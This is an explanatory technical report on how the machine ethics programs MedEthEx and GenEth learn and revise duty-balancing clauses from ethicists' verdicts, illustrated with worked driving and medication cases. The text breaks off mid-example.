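# How machine ethics systems revise duty-balancing clauses when an expert verdict contradicts them

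## Duties, cases and clauses

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines some ability to choose actions on ethical grounds. In one long-running project, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and several colleagues wrote programs that take ethicists' verdicts on particular dilemmas and infer from them a general rule for choosing between two actions. The two main programs are MedEthEx (2006), an adviser for health care workers, and GenEth (2013–2018), which handles dilemmas in any domain.

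The rule is a list of alternative clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for every duty, which specifies how much better the first action must do on that duty than the second, or how much worse it may do. The first action counts as preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The rule is based on only a handful of verdicts, so an ethicist will sometimes disagree with it about a new dilemma, and some of the minimums then have to change. How the clauses work determines which minimums change and what the revised rule implies for dilemmas that no ethicist has judged.

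### Why several duties need a rule

Both programs build on a theory from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that no single characteristic makes every right action right. Keeping a promise is one reason to do something, relieving distress is another, and neither reduces to the other. Ross called such a consideration a prima facie duty, meaning a characteristic that would make an action one's duty outright if the action had no other morally significant characteristic. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if doing so would prevent a serious accident. The promise is still a reason to keep the appointment, but preventing the accident outweighs it.

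Ross's provisional list contains duties of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He suggested that non-maleficence is stronger than beneficence, so killing one person to keep another alive is generally wrong. He also suggested that promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, but he never specified how great the good must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), people on this view rely on the principles when deciding what to do but do not deduce the answer from them.

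Ross knew the objection that his theory gives people no principle for finding their actual duty. Part of his reply was that his rivals have the same problem, since anyone who thinks people should produce the most good has to compare knowledge with pleasure and has no formula for doing so. On his view, a person facing a real conflict studies the situation until they form a considered opinion that one duty is more pressing, but they cannot know this for certain.

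Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that if intuition settles every conflict between duties, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring the duty that favours it the strongest. They also called Ross's theory inconsistent, since an action can be right by one duty and wrong by another, and incomplete, since it yields no single answer. The inconsistency charge seems unfair to Ross, for whom a prima facie duty is a consideration and not a verdict, because considerations for and against an action don't contradict each other. The incompleteness charge is sound, though, and it matters more for a program than for a person, because a program has no considered opinion to fall back on. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons call this gap the "decision principle problem".

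Anderson and colleagues had already tried to avoid balancing duties by using only one. Their earlier program, Jeremy, implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It scored each affected person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplied each score by a likelihood, and added the results. This method always produces an answer, but they rejected utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five.

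MedEthEx uses the theory in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which has four overridable duties: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. The program handles a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health care worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. All the duties except justice apply, and they often conflict. For example, accepting the refusal respects the patient's autonomy but may let the patient come to harm.

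### Learning the rule from verdicts

Anderson and Anderson (2015) point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that Ross's followers, who defend prima facie duties, have offered no decision principle but do hold that in particular cases it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail. The method can therefore start from these verdicts and try to work backwards to a general rule. The model for this is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, adjusting the principles as new cases come in.

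To generalise from cases, the Andersons used inductive logic programming, a machine learning technique that infers logical rules from examples of a relation, in this case "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". A positive example is a pair of actions for which the relation holds, and a negative example is a pair for which it fails. The program searches for if-then rules that together cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. These rules are Horn clauses, which have any number of conditions and one conclusion. Clauses with the same conclusion are alternatives, so the output is a list of clauses joined by "or". *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) gives two practical reasons for choosing this technique. First, agreed verdicts in ethics are scarce, and statistical methods generally need more data. Second, a person can read a clause, trace it to the cases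 behind it, and cite those cases to justify what a machine did.

MedEthEx had its duties and their numerical ranges built in. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson introduced in the 2013 paper *GENETH*, starts with neither and acquires its duties from an ethicist, one case at a time. As a test, they used it to rebuild the earlier medical principle for a slightly different dilemma, about a system that reminds patients to take medication. The fuller account with the driving example came in 2014, and a journal version, also titled *GenEth*, appeared in *Paladyn* in 2018.

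### From features to cases

A *feature* is anything about an action that matters ethically, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. GenEth gives each feature a whole-number *degree*, which is positive if the feature is present in the action and negative if it is absent. A *duty* is an obligation to increase or reduce one feature, and another duty can override it. Each duty also has a degree, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. A duty's degree equals the feature's degree if the duty is to increase the feature, and is the same number with the opposite sign if the duty is to reduce it.

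The first medication case in the 2013 paper illustrates the flip. A patient refuses to take a drug and will come to harm without it, and the system can either notify an overseer or not. Notifying is the right action. Harm is present if the system does not notify, so the duty must be to minimise harm, and its degrees are +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying.

MedEthEx gives each number a meaning. For nonmaleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, 0 that it will probably neither cause nor prevent harm, and +2 that it will probably prevent severe harm. The system represents an action as a list of these numbers, one for each duty. Anderson and Anderson make the strong claim that this list characterises the action completely for ethical purposes, and the rest of the method depends on that claim.

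The *differential* between two actions on a duty, written Δd, is the first action's degree minus the second's. If a duty's degrees range from −1 to 1, its differentials range from −2 to 2. A *case* is a pair of actions with an expert verdict, written as a list of differentials, each equal to the preferred action's degree minus the other's. The *negative case* is the same pair with the actions swapped, so every differential changes sign. If an ethicist prefers notifying to not notifying, the rule must not also rank not notifying above notifying, so each verdict supplies both a case and a negative case.

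### Clauses and principles

A *lower bound* is the smallest differential on a duty that a clause allows. A *clause* (the papers also use the logician's word "disjunct") is a set of lower bounds, one per duty, and a pair of actions has to meet every one of them. A *principle* is a list of clauses. With n duties and m clauses, the formula in Anderson and Anderson looks like this:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if

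(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ₁)

or …

or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙₘ)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two actions, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound on duty i in clause j. Computing p(a₁, a₂) shows only whether a₁ is preferable to a₂, so checking whether a₂ is preferable requires computing p(a₂, a₁).

A clause or principle *covers* a case when it is true of that case. A principle is *complete* if it covers every case that the experts decided, and *consistent* if it covers none of the negative cases. Anderson and colleagues used both words more broadly in criticizing Ross, where a complete theory was one that gives an answer in any dilemma. In the narrower senses used here, a principle can be complete and consistent on six cases and still give the wrong answer on a seventh.

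### The six driving cases

GenEth's worked example from 2014 concerns whether a car's automatic control should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something. There are five duties, each to increase a feature: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. Every list of numbers below follows this order.

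| Case | Situation | Degrees if the car takes control | Degrees if it does not | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object blocks the lane; the driver moves to a clear one | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane; no objects in sight | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
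| 3 | The driver is speeding a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | A hay bale is ahead, a vehicle close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly, and the driver, who is alone and cannot change lanes, starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
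| 6 | A person is in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes, and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

Taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy, so the autonomy differential is −2 whenever the verdict is to take over and +2 whenever it is not.

Subtraction also loses information. In Case 1 both actions score 1 on collision and −1 on lane, because the car leaves its lane whoever is steering, so both differentials are 0. In a constructed dilemma that is not from the paper, the car stays safely in its lane under either action and only autonomy is at stake. Its differentials are (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), the same as in Case 1, so no principle of this form can treat the two cases differently.

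### The five-clause principle, checked

GenEth used the six cases and their negatives to produce a principle with five clauses. The table lists them in the printed order. A duty that does not appear in a clause has the lowest possible bound, so the clause does not restrict it. Written out in full, clause 1 is (−4, 1, −2, −4, −4).

| Clause | Conditions | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
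| 2 | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

Anderson and Anderson report which clauses each case meets but not the arithmetic, so the values in the right-hand column were calculated for this report. Case 1 has differentials of 0 for lane, collision, harm and speed, which rules out clauses 1 to 4. Clause 5 covers it because those zeros and its autonomy differential of 2 are all above −1. Case 2 meets clause 1 with a lane differential of 2. Case 3, the hospital run, meets clause 3 with a harm differential of 2, but its speed differential of −2 rules out clauses 4 and 5. Case 4 meets clause 2 with a collision differential of 1 and clause 3 with a harm differential of 4. Case 5 meets clause 4 with a speed differential of 4 and a harm differential of 0. Case 6 meets clause 3 with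 a harm differential of 2. All six cases meet at least one clause, so the principle is complete.

Anderson and Anderson give a slightly different list, which they read from a graph that GenEth drew. They put Case 1 under clause 4 and Case 5 under clause 5. These two are swapped relative to the printed order, because Case 1 has a speed differential of 0 and cannot meet clause 4, and Case 5 has an autonomy differential of −2 and cannot meet clause 5. The graph probably numbered the clauses in a different order from the printed list. Anderson and Anderson also list Case 4 under clause 2 only, perhaps because the program sets a case aside once some clause covers it. Neither discrepancy affects the principle.

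Consistency takes another six substitutions. No negative case has a positive differential on lane, collision or harm, so clauses 1, 2 and 3 cover none of them. Only one has a positive speed differential, the reverse of the hospital case, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2). It would meet clause 4 were it not for the bound on harm, which it misses by one. That leaves clause 5:

- The reverse of Case 1 fails on autonomy (−2).
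- The reverse of Case 2 fails on lane (−2).
- The reverse of Case 3 fails on both autonomy and harm (−2 each).
- The reverses of Cases 4 and 6 fail on harm (−4 and −2).
- The reverse of Case 5 fails on speed (−4).

Removing any one of the four bounds in clause 5 makes the clause cover at least one negative case, so the values are less arbitrary than they may look. The program arrives at them by raising bounds from the lowest possible setting.

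Anderson and Anderson take the principle to mean that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to persons, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They grant that six cases cannot cover everything a driving system might face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. They also tested it on a panel of ethicists.

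### Points, corners and regions

Anderson and colleagues drew MedEthEx's principle as a solid, which is the easiest way to see what changing a clause does. Each duty is an axis of the space. A case is a point whose coordinates are its differentials, and its negative case is the point directly opposite through the origin. MedEthEx has three duties with differentials from −4 to 4, so the space contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. Only 18 of them are possible positive cases of the treatment dilemma, and the program learned from just four.

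A clause is a region of this space containing every point at or above a certain corner on all axes. The corner's coordinates are the clause's lower bounds. In MedEthEx, the four corners are (−4, −4, 3), (−1, −3, −1), (1, −4, −2) and (−4, 3, −2), in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The first restricts only autonomy, so its region is a slab across the top of the space, two layers of points thick. The region for the whole principle is the union of the four, which can overlap because a point needs to satisfy only one clause.

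Clause 4 of the driving principle restricts only two duties, so it can be plotted in two dimensions, with speed on the horizontal axis and harm on the vertical one, each from −4 to 4. The clause covers every point with speed of at least 1 and harm of at least −1, which is 24 of the 81 grid points. Case 5 is inside this region at (4, 0). The reverse of the hospital case is outside it at (2, −2), one step below the bottom edge.

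Raising a bound shrinks the region by moving an edge inward, and lowering a bound enlarges it. Two hypothetical changes illustrate this. Raising the speed bound from 1 to 3 would leave 12 points, including Case 5. Lowering the harm bound from −1 to −2 would enlarge the region to 28 points, including the reverse of the hospital case. The principle would then give contradictory rankings in the hospital case, placing taking control above leaving the driver alone by clause 4 and below it by clause 3.

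Adding a clause adds a region with its own corner and leaves the other regions unchanged. Anderson and colleagues also use this picture to explain that a principle needs revision whenever a positive case falls outside the combined region or a negative case falls inside it.

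## How a verdict can disagree with the principle

A principle agrees with a new verdict only if it covers the case and does not cover the case's negative. These two tests have four possible combined outcomes, so the principle can disagree with the verdict in three ways.

| Covers the case? | Covers the negative case? | Outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Agreement | None |
| No | No | Silence: neither action ranks above the other | Generalize |
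| Yes | Yes | A verdict both ways: each action ranks above the other | Specialize |
| No | Yes | Reversal: the wrong action ranks higher | Both |

A *counterexample* is a new verdict that the principle fails to reproduce. *Generalizing* a principle means making it cover more cases by lowering a bound or adding a clause, while *specializing* a clause means making it cover fewer cases by raising a bound.

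### The four outcomes in published cases

After driving Cases 1 and 2, GenEth had learned this principle:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

Case 3, the hospital run, has differentials of (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. The lane differential of 0 and the autonomy differential of 2 both exceed the minimum of −1, so the principle covers the case. The negative case, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), fails the first clause on autonomy and the second on lane. The verdict therefore agrees with the principle, and Anderson and Anderson report that GenEth's principle did not change.

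The agreement is partly luck, though. GenEth's list of duties did not include speed or harm until Case 3, and the principle has no bounds on either. It favours leaving the driver in control because the lane is not at issue and taking control would override the driver. The passenger's life does not affect the result. In Case 5, the same two clauses would also favour leaving the driver in control, even though the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason.

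In Case 4, the one with the hay bale, the ethicist's verdict is to take control, with differentials (1, 0, −2, 0, 4). The principle doesn't cover this case because the autonomy differential of −2 rules out the first clause and the lane differential of 0 rules out the second. The negative case is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). Its lane and autonomy differentials satisfy the first clause, which doesn't exclude a harm differential of −4. The principle therefore ranks leaving the driver in control above taking over, the reverse of the verdict. Repairing the principle takes two changes, one to exclude the negative case and one to cover Case 4. GenEth ended up with three clauses.

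MedEthEx's third training case can illustrate a principle that gives no verdict. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would let him live a few months longer, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. According to Anderson and colleagues, the correct verdict is to try again to change his mind. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, trying again scores (1, 1, −1) and accepting the refusal scores (−1, −1, 1). The case is represented by the first set of scores minus the second, which is (2, 2, −2).

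Suppose the principle consisted of only the first two clauses of the finished MedEthEx rule, with corners (−4, −4, 3) and (−1, −3, −1). This is a constructed example, not a record of the program's training. The case fails both clauses because its autonomy differential of −2 is below the minimums of 3 and −1. The negative case, (−2, −2, 2), fails the first clause on autonomy and the second on nonmaleficence. A health care worker who consulted this principle would therefore get no recommendation. Because the principle doesn't cover the negative case, the revision only has to generalize the principle to cover the original case. In the finished rule, the clause with corner (1, −4, −2) covers it.

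GenEth starts with a principle that returns true for every pair of actions in both directions, which Anderson and Anderson interpret as all actions being equally preferable. A principle that covers both a case and its negative therefore treats the two actions as equally preferable, even though the ethicist prefers one. This happened when the hypothetical loosening of the speed clause made the principle also cover the reverse of the hospital case.

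### When changing bounds can restore agreement

These repairs can conflict. Lowering a bound to admit one case may also admit the negative of another, and raising it again may exclude the first case. It would be useful to know in advance whether any set of clauses can satisfy all the verdicts.

If the differentials of two decided cases are added duty by duty and every sum is zero or negative, no principle of this form can reproduce both verdicts. The same test applies to a case added to itself. If no pair has this problem, some principle reproduces all the verdicts, since "changing bounds" here includes adding as many clauses as necessary. The condition and its proof are derived here from the form of the principle, not taken from the Andersons' papers.

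Each clause sets lower bounds on the duty differentials. The proof uses the fact that a clause covering one case must also cover any other case whose differentials are at least as high on every duty. Anderson and colleagues call this a "commonsense inference" when they explain the region that MedEthEx's first clause covers.

Suppose first that p + q ≤ 0 on every duty.

1. Rearranging, −q is at least as high as p on every duty.
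2. A complete principle must contain a clause that covers p.
3. By the property above, the same clause covers −q.
4. But −q is the negative case of q, which a consistent principle must not cover. So no principle can be both complete and consistent.

Now suppose that no two decided cases have p + q ≤ 0 on every duty.

1. For each decided case, write a clause whose lower bounds are exactly that case's differentials.
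2. Each case meets its own clause, so the resulting principle is complete.
3. The clause written for p covers a negative case −q only if −q is at least as high as p on every duty, which is the same as p + q ≤ 0 on every duty.
4. No such pair exists, so no clause covers a negative case, and the principle is consistent.

The principle built in the second half is meant to show that a solution exists. It would be of little practical use, because it has a clause for every verdict and covers only cases at least as favourable, on every duty, as one that an ethicist has already decided. GenEth searches for a more general principle that covers more of the dilemmas nobody has judged.

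When a new verdict joins N decided cases that already pass, the test takes only N + 1 additions, because the new case is added to itself and to each of the old ones. The results for Case 4 are as follows.

| Case 4 added to | Sum |
|---|---|
| Itself | (2, 0, −4, 0, 8) |
| Case 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 4) |
| Case 2 | (1, 2, −4, 0, 4) |
| Case 3 | (1, 0, 0, −2, 6) |

Every row has a positive number, so the reversal was repairable before GenEth changed any bounds. All six driving cases must also pass, because the five-clause principle is complete and consistent on them, and the first half of the proof shows that no principle can be both on a set of cases that fails.

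### The two checks in GenEth

GenEth runs two checks on a verdict before learning from it, and each is a special case of this condition.

The plausibility check requires the preferred action to satisfy at least one duty more, or violate it less, than the other action does, so at least one of the case's differentials must be positive. A case p fails if none is positive, which is equivalent to p + p ≤ 0 on every duty. The plausibility check is therefore the condition with p = q.

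Anderson and Anderson's 2013 medication example shows how this happens. A drug would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want to take it yet, and the verdict is not to notify the overseer. At first, the user entered only one new feature, benefit. GenEth proposed a duty to minimize benefit because the preferred action lacked it, but the user declined to confirm this duty. Under a duty to maximize benefit, notifying scored 1 and not notifying scored −1, so the preferred action was worse by 2 on benefit and had no advantage on any other duty.

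GenEth determined that a wider scale would not help, since the value would still be negative, and prompted the user for a feature that counts in favour of not notifying. The user named respect for the patient's autonomy. This changed the case to (0, −2, 2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and it now passes because of the 2 for autonomy.

The contradiction check compares a new verdict with earlier ones. Anderson and Anderson call two cases ethically identical if they have the same features to the same degrees, and an action cannot be right in one such case while the comparable action is wrong in the other. If the two verdicts conflict, the preferred action in one case is the rejected action in the other. Every differential then has the opposite sign, so q = −p and p + q is zero on every duty.

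This happened twice in the medication example. In the next case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the verdict was to notify. The case scored (0, 2, −2) on the existing scale, the exact opposite of the comfort case. The user decided that the benefit was larger than the scale allowed and widened the scale, which changed the new case's score to (0, 4, −2). Adding the comfort case's values now gives (0, 2, 0), which passes.

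Later the user entered a case in which the patient would get only a small benefit and didn't respond to the reminder at all. The verdict was to notify, and the differentials were again (0, 2, −2). Widening the scale made little sense because the benefit really was small. The user instead removed the contradiction by adding a new feature, interaction with the patient, on which notifying was better by 2.

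The contradiction check does not quite match q = −p. Two cases can have opposite differentials without being identical, because subtraction discards any degree that both actions share. In a constructed variant of Case 2, both actions score 0 on collision instead of 1, and the ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone. The differentials are then the exact opposite of Case 2's, although the degrees differ. A program would detect this conflict by comparing differentials, but not by comparing only the degrees.

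### Conflicts between cases that are not identical

The condition also rules out pairs that neither check covers. In driving Case 2, where the driver is weaving, the verdict is to take control, with differentials (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). A constructed dilemma could have the same weaving but less at stake for the driver's autonomy, and an ethicist could say to leave the driver alone. Its differentials would be (0, −2, 1, 0, 0).

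The constructed verdict passes the plausibility check because its autonomy differential, 1, is positive. It isn't the exact opposite of Case 2, whose autonomy differential is −2. But the two cases' differentials sum to (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), which has no positive entry, so no principle can reproduce both verdicts.

Any clause that covers Case 2 also covers taking control in the constructed dilemma, whatever its bounds are. In Case 2, an advantage of 2 on staying in lane was enough to justify a loss of 2 on autonomy. In the constructed dilemma, taking control has the same advantage on staying in lane but loses only 1 on autonomy, so the argument for taking control is stronger.

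As described in papers from 2013 to Anderson and Anderson's 2015 paper, GenEth checks for contradictions only between identical cases. The software may have done more than these papers describe. If it didn't, it would have accepted the constructed verdict and begun a search that could not succeed, because the procedure is supposed to continue until the clauses cover every positive case and no negative one. The user would never get a final principle or any indication of which two verdicts conflicted. Adding up pairs of cases would identify those verdicts immediately.

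Conflicts between non-identical cases are familiar in other fields, including work on the dominance-based rough set approach, a way of learning decision rules from examples rated on several criteria. In *Dominance-based Rough Set Approach, basic ideas and main trends* (2022), Błaszczyński, Greco and colleagues define one object as dominating another if it is at least as good on every criterion. They assume that an improvement on one criterion should not worsen the overall evaluation. For example, if a student's history mark rises and the other marks stay the same, the student's overall evaluation should not fall. *Class-based Rough Approximation with Dominance Principle* (2011) calls any objects that break this rule "inconsistent", whether or not they are identical.

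Lawyers reason about precedents in a similar way. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, in an a fortiori argument a new case should have the same outcome as a precedent if it supports that outcome at least as strongly. The paper gives an example of two precedents that break this constraint, one decided for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant, even though the second had more factors on the plaintiff's side and fewer on the defendant's. A third dispute should then go to the plaintiff under one precedent and to the defendant under the other.

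Rough set methods can work with this kind of conflict without removing it. They derive a "certain" rule from an example only if every object that dominates it has at least as good a verdict. Otherwise, the example can support only a "possible" rule. Case 2 would support only a possible rule for taking control, because the constructed dilemma has a stronger argument for taking control but got the opposite verdict. A GenEth principle has no intermediate category, since a pair of actions either meets a clause or doesn't.

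The ethicist may still have a good reason for the constructed verdict. Perhaps the driver is on an empty private road, where leaving the lane hardly matters, and the numbers don't reflect this. When changing bounds cannot help, the remaining options are to change one of the verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the dilemmas, or widen a duty's scale so that it records a difference in degree. For example, if the ethicist judged the weaving in Case 2 serious enough to raise its lane differential from 2 to 4, the two cases' lane differentials would add up to 2, and a principle could reproduce both verdicts.

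## Raising a lower bound to exclude a wrong case

When a clause covers a *wrong case*, a pair of actions in the order that an ethicist rejected, the program specializes the clause by raising one of its lower bounds. Raising a bound too far also excludes a *kept case*, one that the clause covers correctly and must continue to cover. The program has to choose which duty's bound to raise, and to what number, without excluding any kept case.

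### One duty

Anderson and Anderson introduced the method in 2013 with a single duty whose degrees are −1 (violated), 0 (not involved) and 1 (satisfied). An action that satisfies the duty is preferable to one that violates it, so this case has a differential of 2 and its negative has −2. The rule "Δd = 2" would fit both, but Anderson and Anderson reject it as overfitted because it covers no other pair. GenEth starts from Δd ≥ −2, which covers every pair, and raises the bound by 1 to Δd ≥ −1, which covers the case and excludes its negative. The new rule also correctly covers a pair that nobody entered, in which one action satisfies the duty and the other doesn't involve it.

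The rule Δd ≥ −1 also covers ties. If both actions have the same degree, the differential is 0 and neither is preferable, but the rule ranks each above the other. Anderson and Anderson therefore treat ties as negative cases and raise the bound to 1. They don't mention that Δd ≥ −1 also accepts a first action that is worse by 1. A bound of 0 would exclude that case but not ties, so 1 is the lowest bound that excludes both.

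The published driving principle still has this problem. Two actions with equal degrees on all five duties have differentials of (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. These differentials satisfy clause 5, which sets a lower bound of −1 on lane, autonomy, speed and harm, and no bound on collision. Differentials of (−4, −1, −1, −1, −1) also satisfy it, although the first action is then worse on every duty.

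Raising clause 5's autonomy bound from −1 to 1 would fix this. The clause would still cover Case 1, the only training case that depends on it, because Case 1 has an autonomy differential of 2. By this report's count, the whole principle would stop covering 80 combinations of differentials, and the first action is equal or worse on every duty in all of them.

### The least specific specialization

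A *least specific specialization* of a clause restricts it only as much as needed to exclude the wrong case. If the program lowered any of the raised bounds, even by 1, the clause would cover the wrong case again. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, took the idea from *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (1999), a paper on inductive logic programming. GenEth has the same aim, but its papers call the result a "most general" specialization.

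The main argument for raising a bound only as far as necessary is that expert verdicts are scarce. A principle learned from six cases is useful only if it also covers other dilemmas, and every unnecessary increase in a bound excludes some of them. Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's driving principle with a rule from a decision tree, another machine learning method, trained on the same cases. The tree's rule covered fewer of the pairs outside the training set, which they considered a disadvantage.

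Wrobel (1993), in *On the Proper Definition of Minimality in Specialization and Theory Revision*, gives a more general reason. A program that learns from one example at a time should change its hypothesis as little as possible, so that it keeps most of what it has already learned. Wrobel considers minimal change well understood for a single clause, but disputes that the same standard suits a set of clauses, where the program must first choose which clause to change.

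The preference for low bounds has a drawback, which GenEth's 2013 medication principle illustrates. Two of the verdicts behind the principle are that the system should notify the overseer in the debilitating-symptoms case and should not in the comfort case. The differentials for harm, benefit and autonomy are (0, 4, −2) in the first case and (0, −2, 2) in the second.

The clause that covers the debilitating-symptoms case must exclude the reverse of the comfort case, (0, 2, −2). A benefit bound of 3 or 4 excludes it, and GenEth's bound is 3. The clause that covers the comfort case must exclude the reverse of the debilitating-symptoms case, (0, −4, 2). A benefit bound of −3 or −2 excludes it, and GenEth's bound is −3.

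Suppose, as a constructed case, that a drug's benefit makes a difference of 3. Notifying has differentials of (0, 3, −2) and meets the clause with the benefit bound of 3. Not notifying has (0, −3, 2) and meets the clause with the benefit bound of −3. Each clause extends as far as the verdicts allow, so the two overlap on a dilemma that no ethicist has judged, and the principle ranks each action above the other. With bounds of 4 and −2, it would have ranked neither above the other. That failure is safer because it shows that the verdicts so far don't settle the dilemma. With the overlapping clauses, someone who checks only whether notifying is preferable gets "true" and has no reason to suspect a problem.

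### Which duties can separate two cases

Suppose a clause covers both a kept case and a wrong case. The new lower bound on some duty must be higher than the wrong case's differential on that duty, to exclude it, but no higher than the kept case's. This is possible only on a *separating duty*, one where the kept case has the higher differential. The new bound can be any whole number from one above the wrong case's differential up to the kept case's. If the clause has several cases to keep, the upper limit is the lowest of their differentials.

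This rule, which this report derives from the form of the clauses, is closely related to the earlier test that adds two verdicts. A wrong case is the negative of some verdict, so subtracting it from the kept case is the same as adding that verdict. If the sum is positive on a duty, that duty separates the kept case from the wrong one, and the sum is the number of bounds available there. Case 1 plus Case 4 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 4), so there is one possible bound on collision and four on harm.

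When GenEth learned Case 4, the one with the hay bale, there was more than one bound it could raise. The clause "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1" wrongly covered the reverse of Case 4, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), and had to exclude it while still covering Cases 1 and 3. A lower bound of 0 on collision would have worked, and so would a lower bound of −3, −2, −1 or 0 on harm. In the principle that Anderson and Anderson report after four cases, the clause has a harm bound of −3, the lowest of those harm bounds.

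The harm bound of −3 was too low. In Case 6, where a person is in front of the car, leaving the driver in control has differentials of (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which meet the clause because −2 is above −3. Taking control meets none of the three clauses that GenEth had at that point, so the principle would have left the driver in control. A bound of −1 would have prevented that ranking, and the finished principle uses that bound.

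### A choice between lane and harm

Repairs that use different separating duties can have quite different moral content. In a constructed dilemma, a car is already steering itself when someone stumbles at the edge of the road. The car can cross slightly over the line to avoid the person, or stay fully in its lane and probably injure them. The ethicist's verdict is to cross the line, with differentials of (0, −1, 0, 0, 3). Autonomy is 0 because the car is steering either way. Collision is 0 because injury to a person counts under harm, as in Case 6.

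The five-clause principle covers this verdict through clause 3, which requires a harm value of at least 1. But the negative case, (0, 1, 0, 0, −3), meets clause 1, which requires only a lane value of at least 1, whatever the harm value. No other clause covers the negative case, so only clause 1 needs to be specialized. The only training case that clause 1 must still cover is Case 2, the weaving driver, because no other clause covers it.

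| Duty | Case 2 (keep) | Wrong case (exclude) | Possible new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | −2 | 0 | None |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | None |
| Harm | 0 | −3 | −2, −1 or 0 |

The program can raise the lane bound to 2 or add a harm bound of −2, −1 or 0. Harm bounds of −1 and 0 exclude more than −2 does, so they aren't least specific. That leaves "lane ≥ 2" and "lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −2". Each covers cases that the other doesn't, so the program can't choose between them by preferring the least specific specialization.

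With "lane ≥ 2", a small improvement in lane-keeping is no longer enough by itself, but a large one is still enough however much harm it causes. With the harm bound, a small improvement is enough as long as the action is no more than 2 worse on harm. Two more constructed dilemmas bring out the difference:

| Dilemma | Differentials | With lane ≥ 2 | With lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
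| Take control from a driver who is drifting slightly | (0, 1, −2, 0, 0) | Leave the driver in control | Each action ranks above the other |
| Stay in lane at the cost of severe injury to someone | (0, 2, 0, 0, −4) | Each action ranks above the other | Leave the lane |

The harm bound looks like the better repair, since a principle that can't rank a severe injury above lane-keeping has a serious defect. But that is a moral judgement, and none of the six training cases supports it. An ethicist's verdict on the severe injury could decide between the bounds. Case 2 and the wrong case would then both have a lane value of 2, so only a harm bound could separate them. A verdict to leave the slightly drifting driver alone would instead require "lane ≥ 2", and if the ethicist gave both verdicts, the principle would need both bounds. MedEthEx makes such choices using a built-in preference among duties.

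### The search in MedEthEx

The clauses in the 2006 MedEthEx program use a condition called "favors" instead of a plain lower bound. Each condition names a duty, one of the two actions, and a number R. If it names the first action, that action must be better on the duty by at least R. If it names the second action, that action must be better by an amount between 0 and R, so the first action's differential must be between −R and 0.

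This example illustrates a search through these conditions, using a constructed verdict and the published chemotherapy verdict. It is not a record of the program's training. In the constructed case, a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because of lifelong religious convictions, and the ethicist's verdict is to accept the refusal. The differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (−4, −4, 3). Suppose the rule so far requires only that autonomy favor the first action by at least 1.

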